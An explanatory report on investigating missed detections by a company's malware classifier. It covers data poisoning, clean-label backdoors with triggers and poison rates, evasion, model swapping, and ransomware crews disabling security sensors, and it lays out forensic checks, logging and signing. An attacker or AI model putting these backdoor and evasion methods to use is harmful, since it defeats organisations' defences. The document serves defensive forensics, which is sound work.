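# Telling ordinary cyber intrusions from attacks on an organisation's AI defences

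## How a defensive classifier works and why it can miss an attack

A defensive classifier is a model trained on examples to label files, network traffic, messages or events as harmful or harmless. Organisations use these models to detect malware (malicious software), break-ins, spam and fraud. Older antivirus products compare a file with a database of signatures, which are patterns taken from previously collected malware. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* that signature matching finds only known malware, whereas a learned model can generalise to files nobody has seen before. There is also far more new malware than people can examine by hand. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, cite an estimate of 560,000 new samples a day.

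Every defensive classifier misses some attacks. A miss may result from an ordinary intrusion, in which someone breaks in through software flaws, stolen credentials or deception without changing what the model has learned. Someone may instead have attacked the model or its training data. Or the model may have become outdated, or its owners may have updated it badly, with no attacker tampering with it. These problems need very different repairs, but each often first appears as a harmful file that the classifier has labelled harmless.

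In an invented case, a freight company with 3,000 computers trains its own malware classifier and retrains it every month. On Tuesday 10 March, an employee in accounts opens an installer that arrived as an invoice attachment. The classifier gives it a score of 0.31, under the 0.80 that triggers an alert, and the program runs. By evening it has spread to 140 machines. That night the company learns that the current version of the model went live the previous Friday, and that in late February somebody signed in to the server that holds the training data, using an administrator's password from an address the company does not recognise.

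### One file's path through the classifier

The installer enters the pipeline at collection, when software on the laptop copies each new program and submits it for a verdict. The attacker wrote every byte of that file. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker controls. It calls this capability testing data control, and anyone who can email the company has it.

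Next, code turns the file into a fixed-length list of numbers, its features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 3.2 million files for testing malware classifiers, uses 2,568 features, which describe properties such as file size, byte frequencies, header fields and digital signatures. The people who maintain this code can change this stage, and so can the maintainers of any outside library it uses. A library update could change the numbers, and therefore the verdicts, without changing the model file.

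The model then converts the features into a score, and a separate setting, the threshold, determines which scores raise an alert. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. The basic model that Joyce and colleagues trained caught 94.48% of malicious files in their test when allowed to flag 1% of harmless ones. It therefore missed about one malicious file in eighteen, even though nobody had interfered. Many real deployments need false-alarm rates below 0.1%, where misses are more frequent. Administrators, deployment software and any intruder who has obtained their rights can change the model file and the threshold. They can usually also suppress an alert by adding an exception for a folder or a sender.

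The file later needs a label recording what it really was. Analysts are the best source of labels, but also the scarcest. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on keeping malware detectors current, describes long waits for manual labels and proposes training on the model's own predictions in the meantime, but warns that doing this naively can make performance worse. Labels can also be borrowed from antivirus vendors, whose verdicts then become part of the company's training data. Joyce and colleagues took labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files past about 70 antivirus products. They counted a file as harmless if no product flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and as malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the rest.

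The freight company mixes these methods. Its analysts label any file that raises an alert, and the company treats a file that raises none as harmless after 30 days unless someone objects. If the installer had raised no alert and nobody had objected, the company would have added it to a later training set as an example of harmless software.

*Trident* (2026), another malware-detection paper, describes the usual practice, in which experts label a selection of new samples and the owners periodically retrain the model on them. The freight company also buys samples from an outside feed, so contributors to that feed can write to the training set, as can anyone with access to the server. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) identifies external and crowdsourced feeds as an entry point for attackers who cannot control the labels.

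A classifier's verdict can therefore depend on a label someone assigned months earlier. In *FALC*, a catalogue of the forensic traces that AI systems leave, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) deliberately put the stages in no order. They advise investigators to search every stage, and an order might tempt them to skip one that seems remote from the crime.

### Six explanations for a miss

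In an ordinary intrusion, the classifier may never have scored anything harmful. An intruder with a stolen password can use the company's own administration tools, switch the classifier off, or start from a machine that does not run it. An intrusion is also ordinary if an unaltered model misclassifies an undisguised file, which happens at some known rate. In the freight company's case, the log holds a score for the first laptop, so if the log is genuine, the classifier scored the file there. It may have been off on any of the other 139 machines.

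Model tampering means directly changing a model's file, settings or contents in memory. Raising the threshold is the crudest form. A score of 0.31 would have passed at the normal threshold too, so a raised threshold alone cannot explain the miss, but a substituted model file could.

In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training records so that the model learns what the attacker wants. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning by purpose. Indiscriminate poisoning increases errors in general, targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning teaches the model a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In clean-label poisoning, every record has its correct label, so checking labels does not reveal the attack. According to NIST, only backdoor attacks require control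 of both the training data and the later input, so an investigator should be able to find traces of them in both the training set and the malicious file.

Evasion disguises the input without changing the model. Disguised malware must keep a valid file format, still run and still do its harm, which Ling and colleagues consider the main difference from fooling an image classifier. Simple edits can be enough. NIST reports that attackers got around a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking and blurring images. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. Their classifier ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time in the ordinary test, but 95.4% of the time when the malicious files came from this collection. At the strict thresholds companies use, that gap means the classifier misses many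 more malicious files.

Drift is change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between that data and the correct label. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agency NSA and several partners, gives the example of a new type of malware that the learned layer of an antivirus product does not recognise. Drift is adversarial when attackers cause it by adapting to the deployed model. *Trident* cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their work to public detection tools, presumably to learn what gets caught. Adversarial drift involves a whole population of disguised inputs, whereas evasion involves one, but there is no sharp boundary between them. Drift that attackers did not cause looks unlikely to explain a miss if the model went live only four days earlier and its training data was recent. Joyce and colleagues found that their classifier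 was still accurate on files up to twelve weeks newer than its training data, although it did worse on malware families missing from that data.

The last explanation is an accidental fault, such as errors in the label feed, a bad update or the wrong version in production. NSA counts it as drift when a data field's units change upstream from miles to kilometres. For an investigator, this change fits better among the faults because the remedy is to fix the pipeline.

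Several of these look alike from the outside. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a case in which an AI assistant starts steering a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. It lists five plausible causes, from poisoned training data to a routine model update. How many an investigator can rule out depends on their access to the system. The freight company is in the best position because it holds its own model and training data. A company that rents its classifier typically has logs and settings, and needs the vendor for the rest.

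### A poisoned model that passes its tests

Rerunning the standard accuracy test is not a safe way to clear a model, as Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) show in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*. They used an earlier edition of the EMBER dataset, with 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, half of them malicious. They chose 100 files from each of 234 malware families and ran one trial per file, 23,400 in all. In each trial they added the same inert marker to the malicious file and to a number of harmless programs, then retrained the model with the marked harmless programs in the training set. Because those programs were correctly labelled, this was a clean-label backdoor, with the marker as its trigger.

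Detection of the chosen files fell as the share of poison in the training data rose. With LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, detection was at most 50% at 4.1% poison, at most 20% at 6.3%, and zero at 8.7%. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 97.85% at 4.1% poison and 97.12% at 8.7%. With a small neural network, detection reached zero at 7.5% poison. The paper's abstract describes a fall in detection from 99.23% to 0%, but the body of the paper gives 99.23% as the success rate of a defence against a different attack, so the figures above are more reliable.

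When Shapira and colleagues poisoned whole malware families, comparing each family's detection rate before and after retraining exposed almost every attempt. The same check was useless against single-file poisoning, because the classifier still correctly identified other malware, including relatives of the chosen file. When set to catch 73% of cases, the check raised false alarms 70% of the time.

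The amount of poisoned data limits how well the experiment represents real attacks. It poisoned 8.7% of the training set, or about 52,000 files, and the paper estimates that an attacker working through public sources would need to upload a few million. The experiment shows that a model can miss one file while classifying others normally, but not that this is the most likely explanation for any given miss.

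### Channel, effect and intent

An ordinary intrusion and an attack on the model can be parts of one event. The late-February sign-in at the freight company may have been an ordinary break-in by someone who wanted a foothold and never opened the training data, or it may equally have been how someone poisoned that data. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST sketch of the subject, puts data poisoning and the compromise of an AI system's underlying infrastructure in the same category, "AI under attack". It leaves open whether the resulting incidents differ from those that existing guidance covers.

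Poisoning can also happen without a break-in, in which case an investigator who searches the victim's network for an intruder will find none. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who only submits files to a public scanning service. Other organisations then train their models on the service's antivirus labels. In a simulation of such a service, the resulting models misjudged 92.08% of the chosen targets, with poison making up only 0.06% of the training data per target.

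An incident can be both a hack and an attack on the AI, so it is more useful to ask three separate questions: through what channel somebody could have influenced the verdict, what changed in the model's behaviour (on which inputs and since when), and whether anybody intended it. Evidence that answers one question is often little help in answering the others. The sign-in, for example, establishes a possible channel into the training data but doesn't show whether the model's behaviour changed.

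A drop in detection does not by itself show that someone attacked the classifier. Dolejš and colleagues added altered malware labelled "harmless" to a training set. With 2.85% of such records, the share of malware the classifier caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Performance held steady when the same kind of files were labelled correctly, so the damage came from the wrong labels, which a careless label feed could also have introduced. The poisoned model still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before, but its threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79 and its false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. Much of the lost detection may therefore be due to the higher threshold, and someone who looked only at the share of malware caught would blame the wrong component. The test used a reduced set of only 12,500 files, but the risk of relying on a single measure applies beyond it.

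### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the freight company decides that this was an ordinary intrusion. It rebuilds the 140 machines, resets the passwords and reinstalls the same classifier. If the model was poisoned, the classifier will pass the next file with the trigger, as it did the first. Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's standard incident-response guide does not presume that the defender uses AI, so a team that follows it may never think to check the model.

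The opposite error, blaming the model and retraining it, is as bad because the intruder is still inside the company's network, still has the administrator's password, and can write to the new training set too.

| Explanation | Does it take a break-in? | Does rebuilding the machines cure it? | Does retraining cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intrusion | Yes | Yes, once the way in is closed | No |
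| Model tampering | Usually, unless a supplier or insider did it | Only if a clean model and clean settings go back on | It replaces the model file, but not altered settings |
| Data poisoning | No, if outsiders can contribute training data | No | Only without the poisoned records |
| Evasion | No | No, the same disguise works again | Partly, if the disguised files are in the training data with correct labels |
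| Drift | No | No | Usually, given recent and correctly labelled data |
| Honest fault | No | No | Only after someone has repaired the fault |

Doing both at once as a precaution has two risks. Retraining from the same store of records trains the model on the same poisoned data again. And if the new version overwrites the old one, the company loses the model that scored the installer 0.31 and can no longer find out why it gave that score.

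## Records to keep before an incident

The freight company needs the old model, the installer and the feature-extraction code to explain the installer's score of 0.31. Many security teams already keep sign-in logs and network records, which help to trace an intruder but not to test a classifier. The records needed to test a classifier are often lost in ordinary operation, for example when a label feed corrects an entry in place.

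| Record | Questions it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw input, exactly as it arrived | Does the file contain a disguise or a trigger? Does it get the same verdict today? |
| Score, threshold and active exceptions for every verdict | Did the classifier see the file? Did the model misjudge it, or did a setting suppress the alert? |
| Model version and hash for every verdict | Which model gave the verdict, and was it the approved one? |
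| Feature-extraction code and library versions | Did the model's input change while the model stayed the same? |
| Training snapshot for each model version | What did this version learn from, and what was new since the last one? |
| Label changes, with author and date | Who labelled such files harmless, and when? |
| Deployment approvals | Who put this version into production, and on whose authority? |
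| Archived models | Which version first gave the wrong verdict? |
| Reference set | Has the model's behaviour changed on files of known origin? |

A reference set is a store of labelled examples of known origin that the company never uses for training. With this set and the archived models, investigators can run replay tests, in which they run the same stored input through the current model and earlier ones.

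The safest course is to archive the whole feature-extraction environment with each model, including the extraction code, which teams can easily overlook. Elastic, which hosts the code for the earlier EMBER datasets, computed their features with LIEF, a library that reads the structure of program files. Elastic warns that a model trained on features from one version of LIEF gives "unpredictable results" on features from another. The operating system also matters, since LIEF 0.10.1 gave consistent features on Windows and Linux but not on a Mac.

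The company should keep a history of each label, because labels can change without tampering. Every antivirus product initially missed the evasive files that Joyce and colleagues collected, and only later scans detected them. If the company stores only the current label, an investigator cannot see what the label was on the day of training, or tell a late correction from sabotage. For each file, Joyce and colleagues store the dates of the first submission and the latest scan, and the share of antivirus products that flagged it.

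### What to log with each verdict

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that writes security guidance. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (27 October 2025) lists twelve fields to log. The framework covers language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and AI agents, but seven of the fields suit a classifier without changes: the timestamp, the identity of the user or machine, the model's name and version, the response time, the confidence score, drift metrics, and a trace or session identifier that links events across systems.

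The other five apply to language models: prompt text, completion text, token usage (the amount of text processed), retrieved documents and tool calls. A classifier's nearest equivalents to the prompt and completion are the input file and the verdict, and it has no equivalent for the other three. Prompts and retrieved text become evidence when a security tool is built on a language model.

A company that followed the list would still have no record of the threshold, the active exceptions, the version of the extraction code or the hash of the model file. The hash matters because an intruder who swaps the model can leave its version name unchanged. CoSAI also recommends logging each deployment, update, shutdown and failure of an AI system, which is as useful for a classifier as for a chatbot.

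### Hashes, signatures and lineage

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. If the freight company recorded the hash of the model it approved on 6 March, it can quickly check whether a laptop holds the same file.

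Comparing hashes fails if whoever swapped the model could also edit the list of hashes. A digital signature makes such a swap harder to hide. The approver signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for another file. This protects the freight company only if the administrator's password does not also give access to the signing key.

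A model often consists of several files, so CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a manifest that lists every file's hash. It advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and release, and users to check the signature just before loading the model into memory. Users may well skip this check. For example, NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but checking those signatures when a system downloads a model is still a manual step, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

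A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and auxiliary files that publishers often leave unsigned, and concludes that signing and checking the entire release would prevent it. For a classifier, the entire release includes the threshold, the exception list and the extraction code.

Converting a model also breaks the link to its signature. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed language models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. None recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), so an outsider could not confirm from the published records that the compressed file came from the signed original. A dishonest converter could sign a backdoored file, and the signature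 would be valid. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and tried to rebuild eight files. They reproduced seven exactly on one type of processor but only five on another. A company that compresses its own classifier to run on laptops should record the build environment with every build.

A valid signature is good evidence that nobody swapped the model file, but even complete signing does not rule out poisoned training data. If the freight company trained its March model on poisoned records and then approved it, the model's signature would still be valid. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind a model-signing standard, describes a signature as evidence that a model came from the expected source and that nobody has tampered with it since. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness, because these depend on the training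 process and data.

The company needs a record of where each training example and label came from and which model versions used it, known as lineage. NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and storing the changes in an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but no edits to old ones. The company should check the database's certificate before every training run and abort the run if the check fails. This check could reveal edits made to old records in late February. It would not detect records poisoned before they arrived through the purchased feed, because the company would have signed them on arrival. The lineage would still identify the supplier of those records.

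*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current approaches lack an efficient way to bind signed statements about training data to the model trained on it. Signing the dataset and the model separately does not prove that the model was trained on that dataset. The company can have the training job write the hashes of both into one signed record, but an intruder who controls the training server could falsify that record.

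### Who can reach the evidence

In their August 2026 process model, Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise an investigation around three levels of access. With white-box access, the investigator has the model's weights (the numbers it learned), its training data and the pipeline that produced the model. Grey-box access covers logs, settings and other deployment records, but not the weights or training data. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs, outputs and timing. Access in real cases is often patchier, and the investigator may have the weights but not the training data.

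The freight company has white-box access if it kept its records. It can compare the March model with February's and examine the training data added since. A company that buys detection from a vendor usually has grey-box access, or black-box access if the product returns only a verdict. In either case, it needs the vendor's help to tell a poisoned model from a mediocre one. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the corrupted financial assistant, the provider traces the fault to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm using the assistant reaches medium confidence and an outside regulator reaches low confidence.

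The vendor may also have updated the model unannounced between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. They list this as an open problem, along with a standard for what evidence providers must disclose, so a customer should negotiate both in advance. The contract can require the vendor to include a score and a version identifier in every verdict, announce updates, keep replaced models for a fixed period and rescore files on request.

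The customer can do some checking itself by submitting part of its reference set every week and storing the dated answers. A sudden change in those answers would suggest a silent update. The customer should hold back the rest of the set, since the vendor might train on what it receives. Watermarks can also be checked without the model file. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks*, describe a classifier of radio devices with built-in responses to particular inputs that identify it as the genuine model. Verification succeeded more than 98% of the time, but Chen and colleagues caution that backdoor attacks may still get past it.

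### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most fleeting evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt that rule to AI systems, ranking evidence from the quickest to disappear to the slowest:

1. The memory of the graphics processor or other accelerator running the model
2. The full text assembled for a language model to read
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
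4. The host computer's memory
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The document stores that a language model searches
7. Records of an AI agent's actions, and its saved memory
8. Model files and training checkpoints
9. Training data, pipeline and lineage

The freight company's most urgent task is to copy the memory of several of the 140 laptops before rebuilding them. If someone altered the model only in memory, a restart would destroy the evidence. The accelerator's intermediate calculations matter less here than they would with a language model, whose answers can vary between runs. A classifier normally gives the same score for the same features, model and settings, so a team that has all three can repeat the calculation.

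Model files and training data come last in the ranking because they are relatively stable, but the freight company's next monthly retraining could overwrite both, so suspending retraining and scheduled deletion is as urgent as copying memory. A vendor's customer faces a different difficulty because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, the provider usually holds the longest-lasting evidence, which is often the best for explaining the cause. They offer their process as a framework to build on, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

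Staeves and colleagues focus more on which evidence investigators can interpret. Their November 2026 life-cycle model, FALC, sorts traces into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. They rate whether existing forensic methods can answer the questions at each stage. Investigators can use established methods to show whether someone replaced the model during deployment, and to date the first abnormal behaviour from test results, audits, backups and version histories. They need adapted methods to find malicious changes in a large training set, and new methods to work out how data affected the resulting model.

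Staeves and colleagues advise starting with governance records, which are ordinary documents, and examining the model itself only as a last resort. For the freight company, this means reading the approval and test results for the 6 March release before running any experiments. That order is sensible, but it doesn't justify failing to archive models. Staeves and colleagues have criminal cases in mind, where a finding must stand up in court, and a company deciding whether to retrain can act on weaker evidence. They also tested FALC on only one case, a crash involving an Uber self-driving car, in which most of the traces were company policies and procedures.

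### Storage for a million files a day

Raw files take up most of the storage space. Suppose a classifier scores a million files a day, the average file is 2 MB, and one in ten is new to the organisation. The other files are already in storage, so keeping the new ones takes 200 GB a day. The file size and the share of new files are assumptions, and each organisation should measure its own. A 500-byte log entry can hold the time, machine, file hash, score, threshold, model hash and extraction version, so logging every file takes 500 MB a day. A list of 2,568 features, at four bytes each, takes about 10 KB. The EMBER2024 training set contains 2,626,000 files, so a snapshot of that size takes 27 GB when stored as features.

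| What to keep | Added per day | Kept for | Space needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry for every verdict | 0.5 GB | 2 years | 0.4 TB |
| Features of every new file | 1 GB | 2 years | 0.8 TB |
| Every new raw file | 200 GB | 90 days | 18 TB |
| Selected raw files after 90 days | 12 GB | Up to 2 years | 7.6 TB |
| Raw files behind one training set | Varies | While any model trained on them remains in the archive | 5.3 TB |
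| Monthly training snapshots, as features | 27 GB a month | 2 years | 0.6 TB |

This comes to about 33 TB, whereas storing every judged file for two years would take 1,460 TB. Archiving a 100 MB model every month for two years adds only 2.4 GB.

Under the plan above, the organisation keeps every new file for 90 days, which gives late labels time to arrive. Joyce and colleagues waited at least that long before collecting their final labels. Keeping only the files that raised an alert would save space but discard every missed attack, and adding a random 1% of the other files would still have had a 99% chance of losing the installer. After 90 days, the organisation keeps all the files that raised an alert or that an analyst examined, assumed here to be 5,000 a day, and a random 1% of the others as a baseline.

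Organisations should keep every log entry rather than a sample, because the entries take up little space and a gap would leave investigators unable to tell whether the classifier scanned a file at all. If a file has been deleted, investigators can use its stored features to rerun a model that uses the same feature format, but they cannot check the extraction code or search the original bytes for a trigger. The file's hash may also help them find another copy. Joyce and colleagues could not release their original files, so they published hashes and code for downloading the files from VirusTotal, but this works only for malware that someone has uploaded there.

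### Privacy limits on retention

The raw inputs to an email or network classifier include people's messages and browsing. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that traffic from a real case contains personal and business data, which investigators cannot publish or reuse in other investigations. It proposes training the model on public and synthetic traffic, then freezing and certifying it before using it on a real case. Outsiders can then audit all the training data, but that data may not resemble the traffic of the organisation under attack.

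The NSA suggests masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic invented ones while preserving their overall distribution. This may work for training data, but masking a message may change its score, so a masked copy cannot replace the original in a replay test. A reasonable compromise is to keep message bodies for a short period under restricted access, then delete them and retain the hash, features, score and label. The retained data may still identify people, so it also needs an expiry date.

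Deletion also conflicts with an append-only ledger, and NSA acknowledges that organisations may need to remove older material. Storing message contents outside the ledger avoids most of the conflict. The company can then delete a message but keep the signed entry with its hash, source, label and date of deletion. An investigator could still tell which models had trained on the message, though not what it contained.

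CoSAI advises setting retention goals when designing the system. These should state who may suspend scheduled deletion during an incident, for which records and for how long. Some organisations will also have to keep records for a minimum period set by law. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to the EU AI Act, which requires automatic event logging and log retention for high-risk AI systems. Most malware filters probably fall outside that category.

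## First checks on the software, the model file and earlier versions

Once the freight company has copied the laptops' memory and suspended retraining, its investigators can ask four questions. Did the classifier receive the installer? Was the model on the laptops the one the company had approved? Does the approved model give the installer the logged score of 0.31? Would an earlier version have caught it? They should ask them in this order because comparing February's model with March's is pointless if the laptops were running neither.

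### Whether the classifier received the file

The quickest check is to look for a log entry for the file on every affected machine. Suppose the freight company finds that the model scored the file 0.31 and let it through on 96 of the 140 machines, including the first laptop. On 31 others, the sensor (the program that collects files and submits them to the classifier) stopped reporting a few minutes before the installer arrived. The remaining 13 never had a sensor. The model never received the file from those 44 machines, so their infections aren't evidence that it failed.

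Intruders switch off defensive software often enough to justify checking for this first. Cisco Talos (2025), Cisco's security research group, reports that ransomware crews tried to disable poorly configured security tools in most of the incidents it handled in 2024. Its figures for how often they succeeded are hard to reconcile. The annual report gives nearly 50% of the time and the Cisco Talos website gives 48% of attacks, but a separate Cisco Talos ransomware summary describes the crews as "almost always succeeding". These could all be consistent if the 48% counts every attack and the crews tried in only slightly more than half of them. The figures cover victims who called in outside help, so the rate across all intrusions may be lower.

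Reports from 2026 suggest that the practice is growing, though they give no comparable rate. *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (Poireault, 2026) describes a quarterly report in which the security company Halcyon found that techniques for disabling endpoint detection and response (EDR) software spread even as ransomware attacks declined. EDR is the monitoring software that a malware classifier often comes with. ESET's *Killing me gently* (2026) examines a suite of EDR-disabling tools that the ransomware gang Gentlemen maintains. *Ransomware Crews Switch Off Security Tools Before They Encrypt, Acronis Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the suite has at least eight variants, which the gang's affiliates can use without building anything themselves. In April 2026, MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of attack methods, made "Defense Impairment" a separate category.

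Machines without a sensor are also common. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports unprotected systems in 29.35% of 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. SANS, a security training organisation, cites evidence from the vendor CrowdStrike that ransomware crews look for such machines. Most of these figures come from companies that sell defensive software, but they all indicate that a missing or disabled sensor is an ordinary finding.

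| Sign of an attack on the defensive software | How to check it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor goes silent | Compare its last report with the machine's sign-ins and network traffic | The laptop was asleep or offline |
| A security service stops | Look for a new driver or remote session in the minutes before | A crash or a software update |
| A new exclusion rule appears | Compare the list with the last approved copy | An administrator wanted to stop false alarms |
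| The threshold rises | Compare the value logged with each verdict with the approved one | Someone recalibrated it for a new model |
| An administrator signs in at an odd hour or from a new address | Ask the account's owner | Travel, or an emergency repair |

A disabled sensor may be unable to report its own failure. Acronis, the security company whose research Hinton describes, therefore advises teams to use a separate system to detect when a sensor has stopped reporting. If a laptop is still sending web traffic an hour after its sensor's last report, the missing reports can't be explained by the laptop being asleep. In *From the field to the report and back again*, Cisco Talos suggests that defenders check in advance whether their EDR raises an alert when someone disables its agent.

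Each of these signs has many innocent causes, so combinations matter more. Acronis recommends a security investigation when a sensor fails at about the same time as a privileged login, a new driver or remote execution. Drivers run with high privileges, and Hinton notes that one tool used with the Qilin ransomware relies on them to shut down security processes. Administrator logins are also worth checking even when the password was correct, because Sophos traced 67% of the root causes in its cases to compromised identities, such as stolen passwords. In *Ransomware in 2025*, Cisco Talos advises watching for unexpected use of administrators' built-in tools, including remote desktop and PowerShell.

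In the freight company's case, the 31 silent sensors are good evidence of an ordinary attack on the defensive software. But they can't explain how the installer got past the working sensor on the first laptop. The investigators find that no exclusions had been added and the threshold was still 0.80, so they turn to the model.

### Comparing the model file with the approved one

The investigators should compute the hash of the model file on each laptop and compare it with the hash recorded at approval on 6 March. They should do this on a clean machine, using a copy of the laptop's disk, because an intruder with administrator rights could make the laptop's own tools report the expected hash. They should check the rest of the approved release the same way.

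A match shows that the file on that laptop had not been substituted when it was copied. An intruder could still have swapped the file before the attack and put the original back afterwards. The model hash logged with each verdict would reveal such a swap, provided the intruder could not edit the log.

A mismatch can have causes other than tampering, so the investigators should first look for the unexpected hash among their archived models. If it belongs to February's model, the update probably failed on that laptop. It might also belong to a compressed build that the company made for older machines and recorded separately. If it matches nothing in the archive, they should treat the file as suspect until somebody can account for it.

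They can then compare the unknown model's weights with those of the approved one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this technique, called weight differencing, as an option for investigators with full access. A few changed weights would suggest that someone edited the approved model, whereas differences throughout would suggest a separately trained one. Comparing how the two models score the same file is more directly useful. If the unknown model gives the installer 0.31 and the approved model gives it 0.94, the substitution explains why the installer was missed.

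All 96 laptops that logged a score turn out to have the approved March file.

### Reproducing the logged score

Next, the investigators run the stored installer through the archived March extraction code and the approved March model. They should do the same with several hundred other files from that day's log to learn how closely repeated scores normally agree. Small differences in the last decimal places are usually harmless, because processors can round calculations differently.

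If all the scores match, the approved model is enough to explain the verdict, so there is no need to suppose that someone changed it in memory. A match is also evidence that the log entries are genuine, because an intruder who faked an entry would have had to run the model to know what score to write.

If hardly any scores match, the most likely cause is a difference between the test setup and the production system, such as a different version of the library that reads program files. The investigators need to correct any such difference before drawing conclusions.

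A mismatch is more suspicious if it affects only the installer. Someone may have edited the installer's log entry, or the laptop may have been running a model that differed from the approved one in a way that ordinary files do not reveal, such as a backdoored copy. If the installer's recomputed features differ from those stored at the time, the problem is in the extraction code or the stored input. If they are identical, the problem is in the model or the log.

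The approved March model again scores the installer at 0.31, and the comparison files match too. The company now knows that the model it approved made the mistake.

### Replaying the file through earlier versions

The replay test shows whether the mistake is new. The investigators run the installer through February's model, using February's extraction code and threshold. The installer scores 0.94, above the 0.80 needed for an alert.

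| Approved current model, retested | Previous model | What could explain this | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the file, as in production | Catches it | A change in what the model learned, through poisoning, wrong labels or an innocent flip. An attacker may also have tuned a disguise to the new model | Test other files from the same malware family |
| Misses the file, as in production | Misses it | Evasion, a new kind of attack, drift, an ordinary error, or poisoning older than both models | Go further back in the archive |
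| Catches the file, which production missed | Catches it | A swapped model, changed settings or extraction code, altered memory, or an edited log | Return to the settings, stored features and memory copies |
| Catches the file, which production missed | Misses it | The same causes. The update had improved detection of this file | The same |

The first row points to learning only if nothing else changed between the two versions. To check this, the investigators can change one part at a time, for example by running February's model on features from March's extraction code. If that model misses the installer, the new code caused the miss, but if the model still catches it, the difference is in the models.

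Scores from two separately trained models may not be on the same scale. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) describes a hypothetical filter for web addresses that raises an alert above 0.9, or above 0.5 if the address is also on a blacklist. After retraining, every .com address scores higher, so the unchanged rules produce different alerts. Investigators should therefore also rank the installer against harmless files from the reference set. If it scores higher than 99.9% of them under February's model but only 90% under March's, the new model does treat it differently.

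It helps to replay the file through every archived version and compare the scores as well as the verdicts. A file that scores 0.83, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78 in successive months is close to the threshold, so almost any update could change its verdict. The installer scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in every version from December to February, then dropped to 0.31 in March, so something in that month's update had a large effect on it.

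The replay test also helps with containment. CoSAI lists returning to a previous model as one way to contain an AI incident, but this will not stop the attack if the previous model also misses the file. February's model would catch the installer, so the freight company can restore that model as a stopgap.

### Why updates flip verdicts without an attacker

Training usually minimises a model's total error across its examples, which doesn't ensure that any particular file is classified correctly. New data shifts the boundary the model has learned between harmful and harmless files, and a few files end up on the wrong side. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a model with a different architecture, even when trained on the same data, can make fewer errors overall and still misjudge files that the old model got right.

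*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a change from a correct verdict to a wrong one after an update, and a positive flip as the reverse. The rate of negative flips is a simple fraction:

negative flip rate = files the old model judged correctly and the new model misjudges ÷ all files tested

The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can barely change even when many verdicts do. If an update corrects 40 verdicts in 1,000 (positive flips) and breaks 30 (negative flips), accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the new model misjudges 30 files that the old one judged correctly.

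Krisiloff, then at the security company FireEye, measured this using 1.1 million Windows program files from 2017. He trained a model on files from January to August and ran it on those from September and October. He then retrained it with its mistakes from those two months added to the data. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%. But the new model misclassified 246 files (0.12% of the test files) that the old one had classified correctly, counting both missed malware and false alarms. When he extended the old model instead of training a new one from scratch, new errors fell to 113.

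In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured flips only among malicious Android apps. They updated models with three months of data at a time and tested each version on past and current apps from two collections, ELSA and TESSERACT. Their main model was a small neural network.

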